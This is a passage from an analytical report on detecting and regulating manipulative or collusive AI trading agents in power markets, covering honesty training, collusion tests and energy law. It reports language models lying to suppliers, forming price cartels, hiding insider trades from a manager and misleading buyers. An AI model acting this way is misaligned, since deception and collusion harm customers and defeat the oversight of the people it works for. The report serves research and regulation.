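Another approach, which doesn't need a detector, is to train an agent so that it gains nothing by influencing a part of its surroundings that the designers choose (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*). They work out what would have happened to that part under some default behaviour, and calculate the reward from this hypothetical value instead of the real one.

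In the simplest experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns one point and the short way earns ten, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The new method calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

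The paper mentions the market price of an asset as something an agent perhaps shouldn't try to influence. For firm A, the default could be to offer both units at cost, which gives a price of €30. The designers would then calculate A's reward by applying the €30 price to its actual sales.

| What A does | Real profit | Reward with the price held at €30 |
|---|---|---|
| Offers both units at cost | €600 | €600 |
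| Shuts one unit | €2,100 | €300 |
| Offers one unit at €89 | €3,450 | €500 |

Honest offers now earn the program the most, so it gains nothing from a false fault report. It still responds to real scarcity. When demand is 120 MW, the price under honest offers is €90, which gives the program a strong incentive to sell all it can.

Ward and colleagues planned to use this method against deception. In their war game, they would score the army as if its choice had no effect on the enemy's. A weak army would then do better by retreating, which reveals its weakness. Honesty would lower the army's average score only from 2.9 to 2.8, because nine armies in ten are strong. A follow-up, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), gives criteria for finding deception in a diagram of causes and effects, and reports experiments that used these results to reduce deception in reinforcement learners and language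 models.

The method depends on a good simulation of what would have happened otherwise. If A's designers wrongly put the honest price at €15, every sale would look like a loss and the program would learn to sell nothing.

It also removes only the incentive to cause an effect, so the effect can still occur. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated article recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the change in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed those tastes somewhat. Similarly, A's program could still push up the price by mistake, for instance by holding back a unit because of a bad forecast.

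### Making language models more honest

The easiest way to try to make a language model honest is to tell it to be truthful, but this doesn't work reliably, as Ying and colleagues' bidders, who were warned against lying, also showed. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models play a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. They used another language model to estimate the buyer's beliefs about the house, and scored how much further those beliefs were from the truth after the conversation than before it. One large Llama model misled the buyer more when told to be truthful, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.67 under ordinary instructions. A Gemma model improved, from 0.48 to 0.33.

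Training worked better. The table compares versions of a smaller Llama model.

| Version | Success at the task | Misleading score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard assistant model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to mislead less | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues say the last version became more honest "without significant sacrifice to task performance", but its success fell by a quarter. Scores varied widely between conversations, but a fall that large across about 2,400 test conversations is unlikely to be due to chance. The middle row is more encouraging, because that version misled buyers about half as much with almost no loss of success. The first improvements in honesty may reduce success much less than later ones.

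In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used distillation to train models to match the word choices of a small model that had been trained on general examples of honesty. They tested the resulting models in an insider-trading simulation based on the one by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, and counted how often agents traded on a tip, hid the reason and kept hiding it when their manager asked. This rate fell from 62% to 15% for teams of three agents and from 31% to 6% for single agents. On general tests of mathematics, science and knowledge, the largest fall in accuracy was 3.19 percentage points. The study didn't measure trading profits, so we don't know whether the more honest agents would have earned less.

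### Comparing offers with cost and changing the scarcity

A developer can also test the finished program in a simulated market before it trades. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a simulator with five competing generators, includes reference bidders that offer at marginal cost, at the highest permitted price, or halfway between the two. A tester can simulate the same day twice, once with the new program and once with the cost-based bidder in its place. For A, what consumers pay would differ by €5,900 an hour between the two runs.

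This measures the harm but doesn't explain it, because honest offers can also differ from cost. A battery operator may be saving charge to sell in the evening, and the operator of a plant that is slow to change its output may accept less than its cost at night so that the plant is already running in the morning.

Varying scarcity helps identify the reason. The table shows what the asking price for A's second unit would be if the program were honest and if it were withholding.

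| Change in the test | Honest program | Withholding program |
|---|---|---|
| none | €20 | €89 |
| A's cost rises by €5 | €25 | €89 |
| C's cost falls to €40 | €20 | €39 |

The honest program's offer depends on A's own cost, while the withholding program's offer depends on C's cost. This test would wrongly flag an honest battery, which also asks for more when it expects C to set a high evening price. The tester could instead shrink the battery to a tenth of its size and leave the rest of the market unchanged. An honest battery would still offer about the same share of its capacity at each price, while one that had been withholding would have less reason to do so.

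### Rivals and forced price cuts

Some misconduct appears only when a program has competitors. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version of Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, in which a model's score is an average of five runs. The solo version can reveal lies to suppliers but not cartels with rival shops. Five runs can also miss occasional lying, since a model that lies in one run out of ten would have a 59% chance of not lying in any of them.

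Testers also have to decide what counts as misconduct. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two. Breaking a promise may be a bad sign, but customers usually gain when a seller breaks a price truce.

To check for tacit collusion, researchers force one program to cut its price and see whether the others retaliate, as in the first of the three tests in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, show that this test can mislead. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market as Calvano and colleagues, then switched off learning. When they forced one program to cut its price, they saw the same pattern, in which the rival cut its price too and both prices then recovered.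 But when they forced a price *rise*, which a colluding program should not punish, the rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs.

In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every starting point. Even pairs of programs filled with random numbers returned to their old prices 70% of the time. So recovery after a price cut is weak evidence that the programs have learned a punishment strategy.

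The price cuts discouraged the simplest form of undercutting, since a single cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But a program that planned its prices around its partner's reactions could have earned 17.5% more on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired the programs with a scripted rival that kept its prices high until it was undercut, then kept them low permanently. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it. They recommend adding forced price rises and scripted rivals to the usual test. These additions help to explain why prices are high, but customers still pay those prices whatever the cause.

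The last test matched programs with rivals from other training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. A tester who used only unfamiliar rivals would therefore have found little wrong with programs that kept prices high with the rivals they had trained with.

### After approval

A program that passes the tests may also change its behavior later if it keeps learning. Calvano and colleagues also paired programs that had not trained together, but let them continue learning. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. In a market with auctions every five minutes, 10,000 rounds take about 35 days. A developer could stop the program from learning after approval, but it would then adapt badly to a new power line or competitor. Alternatively, the developer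 could let it keep learning and retest a copy every few weeks.

New versions need testing even if the last one behaved well. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, though the model joined some price cartels. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs reported that the newer Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote and was the only one of three competing models to start price-fixing.

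Programs that each pass a test alone can also cause harm together. Suppose a local line has room for 20 MW of extra demand, and three companies each have software that adds 8 MW by charging electric cars when the price drops. Each program passes its own test, but together they add 24 MW and overload the line. A market with ten programs has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to test, and updating one program means retesting 9 pairs and 36 groups. A market operator or regulator would have to run these tests, because no company has its rivals' software. The tests might still miss a problem that appears only when all ten programs run together.

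Auditors can instead look at what programs do in the live market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops a test based on regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have made by consistently charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In the quiet-hour example, A and B both ask €89, and A earns €1,725 when it could have earned €3,400 by undercutting. Repeatedly passing up that much money is suspicious. But if A's cost were €88, undercutting would earn it nothing. The paper's experiments show that a regulator who knows little about a seller's cost may therefore fail to detect prices above the competitive level. A would also pass the test when it withholds alone, because €89 is then its most profitable offer.

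### Who pays for restraint?

A firm that stops its program from withholding supply gives up profit, but it doesn't always earn less than a rival that allows withholding. If firm B withholds supply to raise the price while firm A offers at cost, A earns more than B. If neither withholds, both earn much less and consumers pay much less.

False claims are different because firms use them to compete for the same customers. Suppose two aggregators each pass on half of their flexibility payments to households. The honest one earns £3 per home for an event and gives each household £1.50. The other inflates its customers' baselines, earns £6 per home and gives each household £3. Customers have good reason to switch to the dishonest company, and the honest one may go out of business even if its service is better.

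El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, warn that such competition leads to a race to the bottom. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred, and report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 14.0% increase, the trained model beat its untrained version in about 56% of comparisons, while the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One more misleading pitch in about 300 is far too few to explain the extra sales. The other model misled customers more often and barely sold more. A company that checked its pitches and removed the false ones would probably have kept most of the gain.

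The business simulations don't clearly show that honesty lowers profits either. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six competitive games and reasoned in one of them that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and made less money, but it also did worse on a separate test called Blueprint-Bench 2, so honesty may not be why it earned less.

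Testing also costs small companies more relative to their size. A £200,000 test programme would cost an aggregator with a million homes 20p per home, and one with a thousand homes £200 per home. A company that sells bidding software could spread the cost over all its customers and apply the same limits to each, so that none would be at a disadvantage to another. But an owner who wanted fewer limits could switch providers, unless the law required every provider to apply them.

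## What does the law require of firms whose algorithms trade?

If firm A's program learns to report faults that don't exist, the authorities will pursue the firm, since a program can't pay a fine or lose a trading licence. Their two main options are market-manipulation rules, which apply to conduct that misleads the market or makes prices artificial, and competition law, which mostly applies to agreements between rivals not to compete. A firm can break the manipulation rules alone. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with human traders in mind, so a lot depends on whether an authority must prove what somebody intended or only what the firm did.

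### Misleading signals and artificial prices

The EU's law against manipulation in wholesale energy markets, known as REMIT, dates from 2011. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) extended it from trades and orders to "any other behaviour" in these markets. A firm's conduct now counts as manipulation if it does any of the following:

1. gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price;
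2. secures, or is likely to secure, an artificial price;
3. uses a fictitious device or other deception that is likely to give such signals.

The definition doesn't require proof that anyone meant to mislead. A false fault report fits the first test whether a trader or a program sent it. If a firm spreads false information to the public, such as in an outage notice, an authority must show that the firm knew or ought to have known it was false.

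A's €89 offer is a harder case because it may secure an artificial price even though it contains no false statement. A could defend itself by proving that it had legitimate reasons and that the offer followed accepted market practice. It would be a weak defence to say that A's program found this offer earned more, when the unit costs €20 to run.

Great Britain kept the 2011 version of REMIT when it left the EU, and Ofgem enforces it. Its test for misleading signals is the same as the EU's, but the EU's 2024 changes do not apply in Britain. In 2020, the generator InterGen paid £37 million after giving the grid operator misleading information about how much its power stations would produce. British generators also have a licence condition that forbids them from making excessive profits from transmission bottlenecks, even if their offers are honest.

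### When an authority has to prove intent

The US rule is narrower. FERC adopted it in 2006, after the California crisis, and modelled it on the law against securities fraud. It prohibits fraud and false statements in connection with wholesale electricity sales, and FERC must show that the firm acted intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly. However, firms that sell at market prices have a separate duty to give grid operators accurate information, and they can breach it unintentionally if they didn't take proper care to prevent the error.

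Australia used to require bids to be made in good faith, but changed the rule after the AER lost a court case in 2011 against the generator Stanwell. Each offer now counts as a statement that the seller will stick to it unless circumstances change materially. The offer is misleading if the seller didn't genuinely intend to honour it or had no reasonable basis for that statement. AEMC staff think sellers still have a lot of flexibility, because they can revise an offer when their own expectations change.

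Suppose A's program offers cheap power every afternoon but raises the price just before delivery whenever supplies are tight. Because of the afternoon offers, C leaves its slow-starting plant off. The program has no intentions that a court can examine, and A's managers may never have looked at the pattern. The "reasonable basis" test is therefore more promising than a test of intent. If A's own records show that the program raises most of its afternoon offers on evenings when supplies are tight, A has little reason to believe that it will keep to them.

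A 2019 Australian law went further and banned spot-market bidding in bad faith or for the purpose of distorting prices. The competition authority, ACCC (2025), advised that the prohibitions would need review if the market's design changed materially. The prohibitions raise the same difficulty when an algorithm has learned the conduct, because a ban based on purpose requires someone to have had that purpose.

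| Rule | State of mind an authority must prove | Does it cover a false fault report? | Does it cover A's €89 offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and British manipulation rules | Usually none | Yes | Possibly, as an artificial price |
| US anti-manipulation rule | Intent or recklessness | Yes, if A knew or ignored an obvious risk | Not usually |
| US duty to give accurate information | None, but proper care is a defence | Yes | No |
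| Australian ban on misleading bids | No genuine intention to honour the offer, or no reasonable basis | Probably | No, if A keeps to the offer |
| Ban on agreements between competitors | An agreement or understanding | No | No |

### Whose intention counts?

Researchers can define a program's intention by its behavior, but an authority will usually look for the intentions of the people who run it. Suppose A's program starts reporting false faults in March. In April, an engineer finds that the sensors show a working unit and tells the managers, who leave the program running because profits are up. FERC would have a good case that A acted intentionally, or at least recklessly, from then on. For the March reports, FERC would have to show that A had ignored an obvious risk, for instance by letting an untested program send fault reports that nobody checked.

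A rule that requires intent gives firms a reason not to look too closely at what their software has learned. Extending the rule to recklessness reduces this problem, but a firm could still run a few superficial tests and plead ignorance.

Rules based on effect avoid the problem, but they can punish honest mistakes. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?* describes a growing number of REMIT penalties for "fat finger" errors, in which somebody enters the wrong order. In November 2023, the trading company Kinect Energy mistakenly offered far more power in Finland than it could deliver, and prices fell far below zero. ACER lists the case among its manipulation decisions, and in December 2025 the Finnish regulator asked a court to impose a fine. When Bird & Bird wrote, all such cases appeared to involve human traders.

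A reasonable compromise is to define the offence by its effect and base the penalty on intent. If a firm's software made one false report and the firm corrected it the same day, it would then pay much less than a firm that kept the software running.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

The 2024 revision also created duties for firms that use algorithms to trade, whether or not they manipulate the market. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details such as the price, quantity or timing of an order with little or no human involvement. This covers simple rule-based programs and optimisers as well as learning agents. It also covers software bought from another company, and the firm using it to trade must report its use.

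Such a firm must set limits on its trading system and have controls that prevent erroneous orders and breaches of REMIT. It must have a plan for failures and ensure its systems are "fully tested and properly monitored". It must also notify its national regulator and ACER. The regulator can demand a description of the firm's strategies, settings and controls, and the firm must keep records of these for five years.

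These duties allow a regulator to act when it can't establish why a program misbehaved. If A let its program report faults without any check against the sensors, the lack of a check could itself be a breach.

The meaning of "fully tested" is less clear for a program that learns. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) gives reinforcement learning as an example of AI and states that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". A European regulator could interpret the requirement to mean testing against a list of known abuses, but a program that learns may find an abuse that isn't on the list.

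Many firms that trade with algorithms appear not to have declared it. By early 2026, only 671 of the 21,169 companies registered to trade in Europe's wholesale energy markets had declared that they used algorithms, about 3%, which ACER considers low. But most registered companies are inactive. Only 2,812 traded on organised markets in the first quarter of 2026, and the 671 would be about a quarter of those if they were all active. On the exchange EPEX, automated systems accounted for 70% of traded volume in 2024, up from 44% in 2020. A few large firms could be responsible for much of that volume, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the low number of declarations.

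### Spanish bots that jammed the queue

The best-documented penalties for algorithmic manipulation of a power market come from Spain, where the markets and competition authority (CNMC) fined three companies in 2024 for using bots on the continuous intraday market. Its decision against the electricity company Gesternova, *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Gesternova S.A* (2024), describes the scheme in detail.

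Trading in the next day's electricity opened at 3:10 p.m. Around 10 p.m., new capacity often became available on the power lines to France, where buyers were paying much more than in Spain. The exchange gave priority to the sell orders that had arrived first, so an order placed right at 3:10 was worth a lot of money when the new capacity became available.

Shortly before 3:10, Gesternova's bot flooded the exchange with orders that were bound to be rejected, because trading hadn't opened or the orders came too close together. The exchange still had to process each message, which held up competitors' orders until one of Gesternova's arrived at a valid moment. At times in December 2022, the exchange received more than 20,000 messages in five minutes, only one of them valid. The exchange disabled the bot later that month.

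Regulators call this quote stuffing. CNMC treated the flood as a false signal about how much Gesternova wanted to sell. Gesternova replied that it had taken legitimate advantage of a price difference, that others had done the same, and that it had harmed neither prices nor consumers. CNMC answered that firms may compete by offering a better price or acting faster, but not by preventing the exchange from reading their rivals' offers.

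Spanish law allows such a penalty only for intentional or negligent conduct, and Gesternova's emails established that its conduct qualified. After one of many warnings from the exchange, the firm wrote that it knew how many orders it was sending and would have to send more the next day to stay competitive. If a bot had learned the trick by itself, there would be no such email, but the exchange's warnings would still have alerted its owner. If the owner did nothing, an authority could reasonably call that negligent.

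CNMC fined Gesternova €6 million, the maximum for this class of offence, although it estimated that the company had gained €6.83 million. CNMC board member Carlos Aguilar Paredes wrote a separate opinion arguing that the fine was too weak a deterrent. The exchange had sent warnings for weeks before it disabled the bot, and it never suspended the company. Aguilar wanted Gesternova to compensate the sellers it had displaced and to lose its right to trade for at least as long as the scheme had lasted.

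If a firm expects authorities to catch it only half the time, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain to make cheating unprofitable. For Gesternova, twice the gain would be about €13.7 million. The 2024 revision requires EU countries to set the maximum fine for manipulation at no less than 15% of annual turnover, which would be over €100 million for a company of Gesternova's size.

The second company, Axpo Iberia, was fined €1.5 million for similar conduct, according to ACER's *REMIT breaches* (2024). The third, Neuro Energía y Gestión, was fined €1,081,502, according to ACER's *REMIT breach* (2024). All three decisions were open to appeal. In March 2023, the exchange began ranking these orders by price instead of arrival time. This change may have done more than the fines to stop the practice, since it removed the reward for jamming the queue.

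### High prices without an agreement

When A and B both ask €89 on the quiet night, consumers pay the same as if the firms' managers had met to fix the price, but only the meeting would clearly be illegal. US law prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement, and Britain and Australia have similar rules. But a firm may generally watch its rivals and respond to what they do.

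A practical reason for this gap is that a court can order two managers to stop meeting, but it can't sensibly order A to ignore B's prices. If it told A to charge less than €89, it would have to decide how much less, and would then be regulating prices.

Two pricing programs can also push prices up without agreeing or learning anything. AEMC staff give the example of two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 1.27 times the average competitor's, and the other's set its price at 0.9983 times the lowest competitor's. Both prices rose by about 27% each round, until a textbook on flies was listed at $23 million. The staff call this algorithmic collusion, but neither seller had much to gain, because nobody was likely to buy the book at that price.

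Software can still provide evidence of an agreement. In the Eturas case, travel agencies using a Lithuanian booking system received a message through it saying that their discounts would be capped at 3%. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that agencies that knew about the message and didn't object could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. The emails in which language model agents proposed minimum prices to each other would be even clearer evidence. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for the prices its algorithm sets, much as it is for an employee's conduct.

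The Australian batteries that share bidding software fall in between. Each owner has a contract with the software provider, but that isn't an agreement between the owners. An authority would have a strong case if the provider had promised the owners that its software would keep prices up for everyone. But the same bids may be lawful if the software merely overestimates each battery's effect on the price.

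Competition law can also apply to a single dominant firm. The EU bans such firms from charging unfair prices, whereas in the US a high price isn't illegal by itself. Even in the EU, an authority would have to show that A was dominant and that €89 was unfair, which is difficult when the price was high for only a few hours.

### What new laws on pricing software change

California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software in 2025. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers software that two or more companies use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting the recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts at the outset that tend to rule out independent decisions by the companies.

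New York's law covers only residential rents. It treats landlords as having made an illegal agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that coordinates between them, even if they have never spoken to each other.

Neither law bans two separate programs from learning to avoid price cuts, so A and B would still be free to ask €89. Federal regulation of wholesale electricity prices may also limit how far state laws apply to power markets. The two states' laws don't cover Australian bidding software.

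Regulators could also restrict the data used to train bidding software. In a settlement that the US Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage, a provider of rent-setting software, agreed to train its models on landlords' private data only once that data was at least a year old. A similar limit might work for bidding software in markets that keep offers confidential. It would do less in Australia, where rivals' bids soon become public.

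### What regulators can learn from bids

Every order leaves a record of its price, quantity and time. These records are enough to reveal crude schemes like the Spanish one, in which the exchange could count the messages and see why it had rejected them. ACER also tracks how many times traders place, change or cancel an order for each completed trade. This ratio has risen in Europe's continuous intraday power markets since 2016. But updating a battery's offer whenever the forecast changes also raises the ratio, so a high ratio only justifies a closer look.

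ACER collects more than 80 million transaction records a day. In the year to March 2026, it alerted national regulators to 25 instances of suspicious behaviour. It had 453 possible breaches under review at the end of March and, as it reported in August, the same number at the end of June. Some of these will turn out to be innocent. The fines published over the year to March totalled just over €1.2 million, about a fifth of Gesternova's fine.

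From 29 October 2027, reports to ACER will include a code for the algorithm that placed each order. An investigator who now finds two firms bidding alike may have to guess whether they use the same software, as Eschenbaum did for some of the Australian batteries. The codes would help most with this if all customers of a software provider had to report the same code. ACER also planned to begin its own cross-border investigations in the second half of 2026, having previously left investigations to national regulators.

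Bids alone don't reveal why a program chose a price, and checking what information the program receives may not be enough to rule out collusion. AEMC staff cite work by the economist Matteo Courthoud showing that A's program may be able to collude with B even if it never receives B's prices, because it can infer B's price cuts from its own lost sales.

Another proposal is to reset and retrain a program to see whether it reaches the same prices. AEMC staff point out that training takes time and money, so an authority can't reasonably demand this of every firm. A low price after retraining also wouldn't prove that the original price involved no wrongdoing, because programs can behave differently with unfamiliar rivals.

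Some tests avoid retraining by using the random price changes that a learning program already makes. If one firm's program cuts its price one evening, investigators can see whether a rival's program retaliates. This requires a lot of data and wouldn't work on an optimiser that never experiments. Even clear evidence of retaliation wouldn't prove an agreement, so under present competition law an authority could lose its case even if it understood exactly how the two programs keep prices high.

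### Australia's three unattractive options

AEMC staff say policymakers face a "trilemma" in which waiting until programs collude is unacceptable, detecting collusion may be prohibitively expensive, and restricting AI or pricing algorithms altogether would lose their benefits. They recommend that the AEMC form a working group with the ACCC and the AER to develop a response.

The Nelson review, an independent panel's study of Australia's wholesale market, took up the idea. RenewEconomy's *It's been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms* quotes the review's draft, which called for rule changes to ensure that rebidding and algorithmic bidding "do not distort forecasting and price discovery". The energy-data company Modo Energy reports that the panel wanted market bodies to measure the problem and set governance standards. The AER had linked rebids to many episodes of extreme prices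 but found it hard to define when rebidding becomes excessive. The government published the final report on 16 December 2025, and WattClarity's *Final Nelson Review report and ministerial communique released* (2025) reports that energy ministers agreed in principle to its core recommendations.

Declan Kelly, who wrote the RenewEconomy article, thinks officials underestimate how much bidding software helps small companies compete with the dominant generators. Kelly also doubts that the software will collude, because battery owners set their own limits and have different aims, a battery that breaks away from the others can earn more, and software companies would gain little from an illegal scheme.

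Kelly's point about competition is strong, but the last argument is less convincing because tacit collusion without an agreement usually isn't illegal. The law therefore gives software companies less reason to prevent it than Kelly assumes. Eschenbaum also found signs of coordination among batteries with different owners, although the owners' separate aims should make it harder.

Tesla asked the authorities to see what the AER learned from its new powers to collect contract data before changing the rules further. Waiting is sensible if the data are enough to answer the question. Contract data can help show whether a firm gained from a high price, but not how its software chose the bid. Requesting the software's settings and a record of its past decisions would be more useful for that, and much cheaper than retraining the software.

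### Britain relies on existing rules

Ofgem considers its existing rules appropriate for AI, although it may change its approach as the technology develops. Its May 2026 guidance recommends good practice without replacing any legal duty. Examples include overseeing outside suppliers and making specific people accountable for an AI system throughout its life. Ofgem has also proposed a supervised setting where companies could test AI systems before using them.

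In *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, Ofgem asks for views on further guidance about how companies should demonstrate that their AI works as intended. Economics consultancies responded to an earlier request for comments. Frontier Economics (2026) distinguishes between software that summarises documents and riskier systems that act in markets. Oxera wants Ofgem to clarify how responsibility is divided between energy companies and their software suppliers. It also recommends continuous monitoring and tests of actual outcomes instead of one-off audits.

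Continuous monitoring suits programs that keep learning after an audit. Numerical limits, which Oxera also favours, would be easier to enforce than a general duty to be fair. But a limit on high offers is much harder to write than a limit on false fault reports, because high offers are sometimes justified.

Yu's review also calls for clear governance of more autonomous systems. In Britain, Ofgem could look for both manipulation and collusion, because sector regulators apply competition law alongside the Competition and Markets Authority, as the *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (CMA, 2026) confirms. An investigator with both sets of powers wouldn't have to decide at the start whether a suspicious pattern came from one firm's false signals or from several firms' software. Investigators would still need access to the bids and the software's records, and enough computing power to replay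 the auctions.
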